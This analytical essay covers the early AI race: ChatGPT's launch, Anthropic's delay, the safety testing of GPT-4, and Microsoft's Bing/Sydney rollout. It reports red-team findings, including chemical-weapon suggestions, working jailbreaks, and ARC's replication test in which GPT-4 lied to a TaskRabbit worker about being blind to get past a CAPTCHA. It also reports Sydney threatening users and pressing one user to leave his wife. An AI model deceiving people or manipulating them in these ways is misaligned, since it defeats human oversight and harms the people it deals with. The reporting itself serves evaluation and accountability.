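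Zilis put it more strongly at the same trial, saying the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that the release happened without any communication with them. She said this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. Her testimony should be treated with some caution. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and OpenAI's lawyers pointed out differences between her testimony and her earlier deposition. However, she and Toner agree that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand.

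Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, answered Toner in The Economist. They rejected her claims about events at OpenAI in general but did not deny her claim about ChatGPT. Instead, they wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project and that its underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. A new interface on an existing model would not normally need the board's attention. According to The Atlantic, even some of OpenAI's safety staff did not realize that ChatGPT had launched, which suggests that the company did not single out the board.

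This fairly answers the charge that Altman hid something he knew to be momentous, but it is less convincing as an account of what a board needs to hear about. Lightcap himself said the executives spent a whole meeting on the release, and he took the length of the discussion as a sign of its importance. The release also brought a company that had mainly served developers to the general public. If executives were changing their plans because of a rumor about a competitor, the outside directors were best placed to ask how reliable the rumor was and whether it mattered who came first.

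### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic, meanwhile, was holding back the version of Claude it had trained in the spring. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why on a podcast in February 2026. He said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to follow. Amodei called the choice "very commercially expensive" and said it had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, but that the world had probably gained "a few months".

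That estimate is plausible. About seven months passed between spring 2022 and ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to turn a research model into a product. The further three and a half months before Claude's public release in March 2023 are harder to attribute to caution about starting a race, because the race had already started. Anthropic was also a small company without an established product or OpenAI's computing resources, so it may not have been able to launch at scale in 2022 even if it had wanted to.

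Amodei was speaking more than three years later, as the head of a company that competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety. But his explanation fits what Anthropic said in March 2023 about why it had waited. Waiting also put Anthropic at a real disadvantage, since the first popular chatbot gained an audience that no later one could easily match.

In October 2023, while Toner was still on OpenAI's board, she and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that drew on the contrast between the companies. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) proposed that governments and companies can make their stated intentions believable through "costly signals", which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will be harmed if it fails to follow through. The idea is that anyone can promise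 to be careful, so a promise is more believable if breaking it would hurt whoever made it.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost. A government or company can tie its own hands with a public commitment, or sink money into something at the start, such as a testing facility. It can also accept installment costs, which fall due over time, or reducible costs, which it pays early and may later recover. The paper counts Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company gave up future revenue by letting others go first. It says Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause elsewhere.

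OpenAI fared less well in the comparison. Imbrie and colleagues saw GPT-4's system card as a serious attempt to signal a commitment to safety, and said that researchers had received it well. But ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had already led competitors to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews, and this overshadowed the message. They acknowledged that OpenAI had presumably seen no need to publish detailed safety tests for ChatGPT because customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely. Toner and Altman later clashed over the paper.

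The classification of Anthropic's delay is debatable. A reputation for caution can attract employees, investors and business customers, so Anthropic may have recovered part of what it gave up, which would make the cost partly reducible. More fundamentally, the delay could only work as a signal if others knew about it, and Anthropic did not announce in 2022 that it had a finished chatbot and was choosing not to release it. If Hao's account is right, OpenAI's executives believed Anthropic was going to release one, just when its restraint could have done the most good.

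### A rival that was not about to launch

The rumor led OpenAI to believe that Anthropic was close behind. This was partly correct, since Anthropic did have a model that could have competed with GPT-3.5. Other companies had working chatbots too, including DeepMind, which had recently presented Sparrow. But according to Hao, OpenAI was wrong about what Anthropic intended to do. Intentions are harder for an outsider to judge than technical ability, because a company can change its plans quickly and has no reason to publish them.

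ChatGPT's release partly fits what Armstrong and colleagues' model implies about hidden rivals, since a mistaken belief seems to have had the same effect as a true one. But OpenAI's executives were worried about public attention and afraid of coming second with a chatbot, and this fear did not come from overestimating Claude's quality. OpenAI had GPT-4 in reserve and had good reason to think it was better than anything Anthropic had, but having a better unreleased model did not ease the fear.

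Acting on the rumor also seemed to carry little risk, because the model was old, its label was modest and OpenAI expected an audience in the tens of thousands. Even if executives gave the rumor only a 10% chance of being true, hurrying would make sense to them as long as they thought being second would be more than ten times as bad as rushing. Rushing out an untested and more powerful model would have seemed much riskier, so the episode is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do when it thought the danger was serious. The executives did not bring GPT-4's release forward in response to the rumor.

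OpenAI might have lost little by waiting to release ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out three and a half months later, and according to Amodei, Anthropic would not have released a chatbot first in that time. Google had been holding back its own conversational models for more than a year. OpenAI could not have known all this in November 2022, and another company might still have released one first. But the launch gave both rivals a new reason to release, and both released chatbots in March 2023.

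## The seven months between training and releasing GPT-4

While ChatGPT was gaining its first hundred million users, OpenAI had already trained a much better model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it a little over seven months later, on 14 March 2023, although Microsoft had put a version of it into Bing in February. OpenAI said it had spent most of this time making the model safer. This gap is the best evidence that the company slowed down while it was ahead, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether OpenAI could have released GPT-4 sooner.

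### What OpenAI had in August 2022

"Finished training" almost certainly refers to pre-training. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on making its models do what people want, told Fortune that OpenAI spent about six months after pre-training making GPT-4 safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says…*).

A usable version already existed in August 2022. Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video software company Waymark, recalls getting access that month as a customer in his November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. OpenAI encouraged him to use the preview to explore "new potential features and products". OpenAI had given this version some RLHF (training on human ratings), but only to make it helpful, so it tried to satisfy any request, however harmful.

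Labenz wrote within hours that he was using GPT-4 instead of a search engine. OpenAI's staff seemed less sure of the model. They told him it was stronger than earlier models, but that those had not been good enough to break through and this one might not be either.

This suggests that OpenAI could have sold GPT-4 to software developers in autumn 2022 if it had been willing to sell a model that would help with almost anything. Labenz was an unusually enthusiastic user, so his reaction is not a reliable guide to how most customers would have reacted. But OpenAI had let developers use GPT-3.5 within a few months of training it, which also suggests an early sale was possible.

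### Outside experts attack the model

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to look for dangerous behavior in GPT-4. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risks, law and education. The system card describes a repeated cycle in which OpenAI guessed which areas were riskiest, had people test them, added safeguards and tested again. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts, who mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, probably influenced what they found.

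The amount of testing was modest. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers and reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and that OpenAI paid most of those interviewed about $100 an hour. At that rate, fifty people would work 500 to 2,000 hours in total, which is at most about a year's work for one person and would cost no more than $200,000. This work did not require seven months, but it took a long time because OpenAI spread it out and retrained the model along the way.

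The experts found serious problems. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. When he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it found somewhere to have the compound made. OpenAI then collected more training data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals.

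Other testers were less worried. In *What happened when WMD experts tried…* (Gaulkin, 2023), Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, said she had spent about 10 hours on the model, mostly using a version without safety training, and "didn't think it was that scary". According to Murgia, she and other security experts also found that the model's answers became considerably safer during testing.

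Many of the testers Murgia interviewed thought OpenAI had assessed the model rigorously, but Labenz did not. He counted only about 30 participants, thought half of them were barely engaged, and complained that OpenAI gave them little guidance. He worked on the project for two months, at 80 hours a week by his own account. Near the end, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it answered a blunt question about how to kill as many people as possible.

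Labenz asked whether the model had to meet any set conditions before release, and OpenAI would not tell him. It later removed him from the project for discussing it with people outside the company. His removal might have biased his account, but the same essay praises much of what OpenAI did afterwards, and he had told the company he supported releasing GPT-4. He also left before ChatGPT came out and saw only the first part of the work, so his complaints and the other testers' praise could both be fair.

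### The test of autonomous replication

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and make copies of itself without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run computer code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

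ARC also gave the model smaller tasks that such a plan might need, such as tricking a particular person with a fake message or installing another language model on a new server. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then gave it the answer to the puzzle.

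GPT-4 was ineffective at the whole task. But ARC had tested only early versions, and it could not fine-tune them (give them extra training for the task). The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, two areas where weaknesses had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" of these abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ARC called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

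OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these limits, and the early versions failed clearly enough that the immediate danger was probably small. But it released GPT-4 before the test it had described as necessary was done. If the release had depended on that test, OpenAI would have given ARC the final version and waited for the result.

### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI used the experts' findings in post-training. GPT-4 first learned to imitate good answers that people had written. People then ranked several answers to the same request for RLHF, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model. This model scored GPT-4's answers during the rest of its training.

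With this method, the model might give advice on committing a crime or refuse a harmless request if OpenAI's instructions to the human raters were not specific enough. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version refused and gave a short lecture on the dangers of smoking.

To correct both kinds of mistake, OpenAI added what it called rule-based reward models. Each was a copy of GPT-4 that graded answers using a rubric written by people, similar to a multiple-choice form. It could classify an answer as a proper refusal, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe reply. The grade counted as an extra reward in training, which GPT-4 earned by refusing requests known to be harmful and answering those known to be harmless. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar but acceptable ones, to teach GPT-4 where the boundary was.

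OpenAI also tried to reduce the number of false statements GPT-4 made. It collected ChatGPT answers that users had reported as untrue and used them in training the reward models. To address cases where GPT-4 misreported a text it had been given, OpenAI had the model list the errors in its own answer, rewrite the answer without them and check again, up to five times. The company then used the original and corrected answers as training data.

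Some of this work relied on reports from ChatGPT's users, which OpenAI could get only by releasing the weaker model first, on 30 November. Labenz took ChatGPT's release as a sign that OpenAI was trying out its safety training on a weaker model, and found the results far better than what he had seen as a tester. This supports OpenAI's argument for releasing systems in stages. But the same feedback made GPT-4 a better product, so the time OpenAI spent using it does not count purely as caution.

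### What the work achieved

At launch, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Both figures come from evaluations that OpenAI wrote and ran itself.

The 40% is a relative increase. In its technical report, OpenAI reported the gain in factual accuracy as 19 percentage points. If both figures describe the same result, GPT-3.5 answered a little under half of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about two thirds. The questions were designed to be difficult, so the error rate in ordinary use was probably lower. On a public set of prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, GPT-4 produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

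All these figures compare GPT-4 with an older, weaker model. They don't measure how much safer GPT-4 became between August and March, because some of the improvement came from better pre-training. Jakub Pachocki, one of the researchers who built GPT-4, told Kahn that its accuracy seemed to come partly from its larger size and from more data.

OpenAI gave a more useful before-and-after comparison for false statements. It wrote that its work had raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. For dangerous requests, it printed answers from the early and final versions side by side. For example, the early version answered questions about planning attacks, and the final one refused. These examples make the improvement look large, but OpenAI acknowledged picking them by hand.

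Some known problems remained, including "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. According to Labenz, a prompt he had used as a tester to make GPT-4 write fraudulent messages worked on every version until November 2023. He thought OpenAI could have fixed this with modest resources and had chosen other priorities.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" He argued that the safeguards, the company's monitoring of users and the improvement over GPT-3.5 made it appropriate to go ahead. So OpenAI released GPT-4 when it judged the remaining risk acceptable, and it has not published a standard that the model had to meet.

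OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version for harmful behavior on 10 March, four days before the release. They had tested similar versions earlier, but a test that late was probably a final check, and only a very bad result would likely have delayed the release.

John Burden, a University of Cambridge researcher who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, told Gaulkin that it was "quite novel" for a company to cover so many risks of a particular model in as much detail as the system card did. He also warned that companies that test their own products can come under pressure to hide bad results.

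### The advice to wait another six months

The system card also has a short section on how releasing GPT-4 might affect other AI developers. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more powerful AI sooner. It said this was one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and "iteration" before the launch.

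The company also recruited forecasters based on their records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how choices about the release, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI's answer on publicity was that recent releases had shown that a quiet launch may do little to prevent acceleration when the public can easily use a new ability. It was presumably referring to ChatGPT's modest launch. The answer is reasonable, but it strengthens the case for delay, because if OpenAI couldn't limit a release's effect by keeping quiet about it, timing was one of the few other ways to do so.

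OpenAI gave no reason for rejecting the delay. It also did not publish how large an effect the forecasters expected or which signs of acceleration they considered. If they expected only a small benefit, releasing in March could have been sensible. The company called its forecasting "still experimental", so it may not have trusted the predictions very much.

A separate OpenAI study found that GPT-4's main international effect would most likely be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. So OpenAI released GPT-4 despite expecting it to accelerate AI development somewhat.

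OpenAI may have thought the danger from racing still lay in the future. In a footnote to this section, it quoted its charter, a statement of principles that expresses concern about a race in "late-stage" AGI development. If OpenAI's leaders did not think GPT-4 was close to AGI, they could worry about races in general and still see little reason to hold back this model. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts the same behavior from companies that consider their current systems fairly harmless.

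Altman's view of his competitors could also have made him less willing to wait. According to Mollman (2023), he warned in an ABC News interview the week of the launch that other developers would leave out some of OpenAI's safety limits. Someone who expects careless rivals to release similar systems soon will see less benefit in delaying a more carefully built one. But Altman did not give this as his reason for rejecting the forecasters' advice.

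A further six-month delay, which OpenAI's forecasters had considered, would have moved the release to mid-September 2023. Claude 2, Anthropic's strongest model by then, was still well behind GPT-4 on MMLU, and Google had announced Gemini but not released it. OpenAI would probably still have had the best public model then, although it would have given up half a year of GPT-4 revenue and might have lost some developers to competitors. It could not have known in March that its lead would last, when it had little information about what Google was building.

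### Six months or eight

An early version of the system card said OpenAI had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The later version says six months, without explaining the change, and adds in a footnote that some of the safety work, such as tests of earlier versions of the model, began before that.

Early August to 14 March is about seven and a third months, so eight months is slightly too long unless it includes work done before training finished. Six months matches what Lowe told Kahn and the launch announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4". The lower figure is probably more accurate for the main work.

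The discrepancy matters less than what the number includes, because "iteration" can mean almost any improvement to a model, such as making it easier to use. We can't tell from either figure how much earlier OpenAI would have released GPT-4 if it had cared only about selling it.

### Whether OpenAI held back a finished model

OpenAI presented the wait as a deliberate choice. In January 2023, Altman said the company would release GPT-4 only when it could do so "safely and responsibly". The Decoder also quotes him as saying OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like". By this account, OpenAI had the best model in the world and held it back for months to make it safer.

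Skeptics objected that every model needs months of post-training before it is fit for the public. OpenAI could have done its safety work during those months without adding much time, and then described the whole period as safety work. Skeptics could also point to the erratic behavior of the version in Bing in February as a sign that GPT-4 was still not ready. Some of the remaining delay might have come from ChatGPT, whose success gave OpenAI an overloaded service to run and a lot of new feedback to use.

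The version of GPT-4 that Labenz used in August was already useful, which counts against the strongest form of this objection. Most of what it lacked was the ability to refuse dangerous requests and avoid false statements. OpenAI later released stronger models after much shorter testing, so seven months was not a fixed requirement, although experience with GPT-4 must have made later work faster.

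But the skeptics are right that safety and product quality overlapped. A company that cared about safety only to protect its reputation would still have hesitated to give the public a chatbot that suggested ways to kill people. Meta had withdrawn Galactica over a less serious problem. A purely commercial OpenAI might have sold the August version to selected businesses, but it would probably have wanted several more months of training before offering it to everyone.

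The claim that ChatGPT changed the schedule is harder to support. According to Roose, OpenAI was already planning in mid-November to release GPT-4 in early 2023, and the mid-March release roughly fits that plan. ChatGPT's success could have moved the release some weeks earlier or later, but it does not explain most of the wait.

OpenAI was short of chips, but that doesn't explain the delay very well either. At launch, it expected to be "severely capacity constrained", so it limited how much paying subscribers could use GPT-4 and put developers on a waiting list. It could have released the model to a small number of customers in the autumn with similar limits.

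Weak competitive pressure probably made the wait easier. Just over half of the wait came before ChatGPT's launch, when few people outside OpenAI knew how good GPT-4 was and the company had no large audience to lose. Google's best published result was well behind GPT-4's. OpenAI also got some benefit from GPT-4 before releasing it, because its staff used it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming.

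The pressure to release GPT-4 increased after 30 November, as rivals hurried to respond to ChatGPT, but OpenAI held the model back for another three and a half months. These months are better evidence of caution than the earlier ones, because the company had more to gain from a quick release. However, ChatGPT was growing very fast on the older model and had no popular competitor, so OpenAI was not losing customers by waiting.

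Several facts suggest that OpenAI was cautious. It started testing for dangers as soon as training ended, the tests found problems, and it spent months trying to fix them. It could probably have sold GPT-4 to some customers several months earlier, and concern about misuse was probably a large part of why it didn't. According to Futurism's *How About a Break?*, Aviv Ovadya, another of the outside testers, argued that companies had few incentives to do such testing at all, "let alone slow down AI releases enough" to do it properly.

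The evidence that OpenAI waited to avoid a race is much weaker. The company gave concern about racing as one of its reasons for waiting, but its forecasters had predicted that a further delay would reduce acceleration, and it released GPT-4 without one. It had also released ChatGPT in the middle of this period, partly because it feared being second, and that release did more than any other to start the race.

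Anthropic released Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, though there is no public evidence that either company chose the date because of the other. Anthropic had no model on general release while OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back, so the wait does not show what OpenAI would have done if a strong competitor had already been taking its customers.

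## Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave some people access to early versions before OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023. In 2022, it tested one with a small number of Bing users in India without first getting the safety review it had agreed on with OpenAI. From 7 February 2023, everyone it admitted to the preview of its new search engine also got answers from an early version.

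### What Microsoft had bought

By early 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, including a $2 billion round in 2021, according to Quartz (2026). GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return, about seven times the total investment.

Microsoft could also use OpenAI's models in its own products, which mattered more for the timing of GPT-4. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Nadella had a legal reason to play down Microsoft's influence, because Musk was suing Microsoft too. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents on the January deal, went further, writing that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until it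 had repaid the money and more. The distinction made little difference for GPT-4, because Microsoft could release a product that used the model without controlling OpenAI.

Microsoft insisted on this access partly because it worried about depending on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an internal email in April 2022, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had used Microsoft's software in its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.

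Microsoft also had a reason to hurry. In a 2019 email quoted by Fortune (2024), its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned Nadella and Bill Gates that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale". He was worried about Google, which also dominated web search, while Bing was a distant rival. Unlike Google, Bing had little to lose from a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers, and it might gain users.

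OpenAI, the leader in language models, had given its best model to a company that was far behind Google in search. Even if OpenAI's lead made it more patient, that lead would not have had the same effect on Microsoft.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI did have a joint safeguard, the Deployment Safety Board. In a statement of its safety policies for the British government, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or before further use in products.

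Staff at both companies prepared detailed records for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. These records included the results of deliberate attacks and, where appropriate, outside tests. The review also covered "capability discovery", the search for abilities the developers might not know a model has. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product in which it planned to use the model.

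The board could in principle give OpenAI a say in when Microsoft released something, but when Microsoft described the process, it did not explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting, told Roose (2024) that safety procedures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the test in India as his example.

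### The test in India

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. By the user's account, it became rude after being compared to a robot. When the user threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic (Mollman 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*), but they closely resemble those American users received three months later.

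Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The customer service representative who replied on the forum did not seem to know what the chatbot was and asked whether this was "a Bing issue".

The complaint became widely known only in February 2023, after the new Bing had started behaving the same way. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, had just written that Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Microsoft therefore had a warning about the chatbot eleven weeks before the launch, but it seems nobody with the power to act on it had read it.

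Microsoft also changed its account of which model it had been testing. In February 2023 a spokesperson said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that used "earlier models", which Microsoft had started testing in India in late 2020. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told Roose that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 version contained GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this and said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

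After the New York Times published Roose's article, Shaw withdrew the denial. He said Microsoft had done more research and found that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. A flight is a trial of a new feature with a limited group of users. Shaw added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

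The 2023 statement may have been accurate about how the testing began, but it gave the impression that Indian users had used only older technology. The 2024 denial was wrong. If it was an honest mistake, Microsoft had kept poor track of where it had used an unreleased model.

It is unclear whether GPT-4 wrote the replies in the November complaint. Shaw's phrase "mixed in" suggests that other models produced many of the answers, so an older model could have written these replies. But Kokotajlo said that the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, which makes it more likely that GPT-4 caused at least some of this behavior.

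Former OpenAI staff have since confirmed that people at the company considered the test a breach of the rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article in which an employee asks Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

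Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If that is true, Microsoft knowingly overrode its partner. But the article misdates Microsoft's admission by almost two years, and it may have confused the Indian test with the February 2023 launch, when OpenAI reportedly did give such advice.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for AGI, testified about the test in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said that the model had not posed a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but Microsoft had admitted the main facts two years earlier.

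Campbell's view seems right. A small trial of a rude chatbot could not do much harm, and the board eventually approved it. But a review held after the public has started using a model is too late to prevent harm from that early use. Microsoft later cited GPT-4 to the British government as an example of a model that went through the joint process, and did not mention in that passage that some people had used it before the review.

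### The launch of the new Bing

Microsoft had been testing its chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the launch reportedly surprised the company. According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice. If OpenAI's executives decided on the launch in mid-November, as Roose reported, the notice was probably closer to two weeks.

Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", according to IANS's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Others thought Bing could learn from how people used ChatGPT. The Journal also described frustration among Microsoft's researchers, most of whom could not see the inner workings of the models their company was paying for.

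The Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about rushing to put an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. OpenAI said that reducing inaccurate and strange answers might take time and suggested that Microsoft move more slowly, but Microsoft went ahead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI was concerned about using the model without further training.

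Nadella and Altman presented the new Bing together on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft would not identify the model and said only that it was more advanced than GPT-3.5. The next day, Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* suggested that it might be GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed this on 14 March.

In an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would have to come out and show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added. Five weeks later, OpenAI warned in GPT-4's system card about the danger of setting off a race between developers. Microsoft, its largest investor, had already used the model to provoke one, and OpenAI's chief executive had been at the Bing launch.

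Microsoft did do some safety work. According to its *The new Bing* (2023), the company began studying GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and, together with OpenAI, attacked the model to see how it behaved without additional safeguards. Several teams then tested the Bing chatbot itself. Microsoft also put early users on a waiting list so that it could correct problems before more people had access.

These tests did not prepare it for how Bing would behave in long conversations. A week after the launch, Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. It wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The conversation left him "deeply unsettled". Other users reported that the chatbot argued with them or gave false information.

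Microsoft explained that very long conversations could confuse the model and change its tone. This is plausible given how Bing worked. With every new message, the system sent the model the recent conversation, search results and a standing set of instructions, or "metaprompt", on how to behave. A model that continues text tends to keep to the style of the text it is given, so once a conversation had turned strange, the model's replies could easily become more so.

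Within days, Microsoft capped the number of exchanges a user could have in each conversation and each day. Bing also started to end conversations about its feelings or about Sydney with a polite refusal. Such a cap is easy to introduce, and Microsoft might have had one on launch day if it had followed up the complaints from India.

Scott told Roose that these problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, made a similar argument that month, saying that a company has to get a product out and test it with people. OpenAI defended ChatGPT in much the same way. The argument is reasonable for public testing in general but weak for this launch, because Microsoft had already tested the chatbot on the public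 in India and overlooked complaints about the same kind of behavior.

Rushing did not gain Microsoft much in search either. By October 2023, Nadella was testifying in an antitrust case about how powerful Google still was (Oreskovic, 2023, *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*). *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (The Decoder, 2023) reported that he now attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance".

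### How far OpenAI was responsible

Microsoft chose to run the Indian test without a review and set the date of the Bing launch. If the Journal's report is correct, OpenAI gave good advice and Microsoft ignored it. But the report relies on anonymous sources and appeared four months after the launch had gone badly, when people at OpenAI had reason to distance themselves from the launch.

It is also hard to reconcile with Shaw's 2024 statement that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the release in early 2023. OpenAI presumably had representatives on any such joint body. They may have raised concerns and then agreed to the release, or one group at OpenAI may have objected while another signed off. In either case, OpenAI did not use the review to stop a launch it thought was premature. Kokotajlo similarly said that the board learned of the unapproved test in India and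 did nothing to prevent a wider release.

OpenAI was in a poor position to refuse Microsoft. Microsoft had announced its new investment only two weeks before the Bing launch, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers to train and run its models. But OpenAI had accepted this dependence willingly. According to Gizmodo, Altman told Microsoft by email during negotiations in February 2021 that OpenAI hoped to make it a lot of money soon. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that Microsoft, its main investor, would want to use its best model.

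OpenAI had also increased the pressure on Microsoft by launching ChatGPT. The New York Times, in a story republished by Communications Today, reported that ChatGPT's success had made Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks with their ethical guidelines. The story cited fifteen current and former employees of the two companies, as well as internal documents. When Bing's chatbot gave bad responses, OpenAI did not publicly criticize the launch. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft both cited feedback about such problems as one reason for releasing the technology to the public.

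OpenAI bears little of the blame for the Indian test, which Microsoft seems to have started without telling the safety board. OpenAI bears more for the February launch, because it knew about the plan, reportedly thought the model needed more training, and took part anyway.

### Whether OpenAI kept GPT-4 back until March

OpenAI did not sell GPT-4 to developers or offer it in ChatGPT until 14 March, but anyone who got through Bing's waiting list, including Google's engineers, could use an early version five weeks before that. This weakens what looked like the better evidence of caution, the fifteen weeks between ChatGPT's launch and GPT-4's release.

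The test in India weakens the claim less because it was small and apparently happened without OpenAI's approval. It is evidence about how well OpenAI could enforce a delay rather than whether OpenAI wanted one.

The Bing version was also unfinished. Microsoft had adapted it for search, and outside developers could not build their own services with it. OpenAI continued its safety work in the remaining weeks before its own release, and its reported advice to Microsoft suggests that it thought the model needed more time. On this evidence OpenAI was more cautious than Microsoft, but it had given Microsoft the access it needed to release GPT-4 first.

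## Google's "code red" and the response of other rivals

Google had its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but only a limited number of outsiders could try it. On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", meaning that a competitive threat took priority over other work. Google then hurried out a public chatbot and reorganized its AI research, while other companies released models or raised money to build them.

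### Why Google had held back

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its main competitors, in 2017. The company announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to a New York Times article republished by Communications Today. Its next chatbot, LaMDA, became famous in summer 2022, when a Google engineer wrongly claimed that it was sentient.

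One reason for not releasing these chatbots was that they made things up. Zoubin Ghahramani, who led Google's AI research group, Google Brain, said before ChatGPT's release that chatbots were "not something that people can use reliably on a daily basis" (Business Insider, *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red' amid the rising popularity*, 2022).

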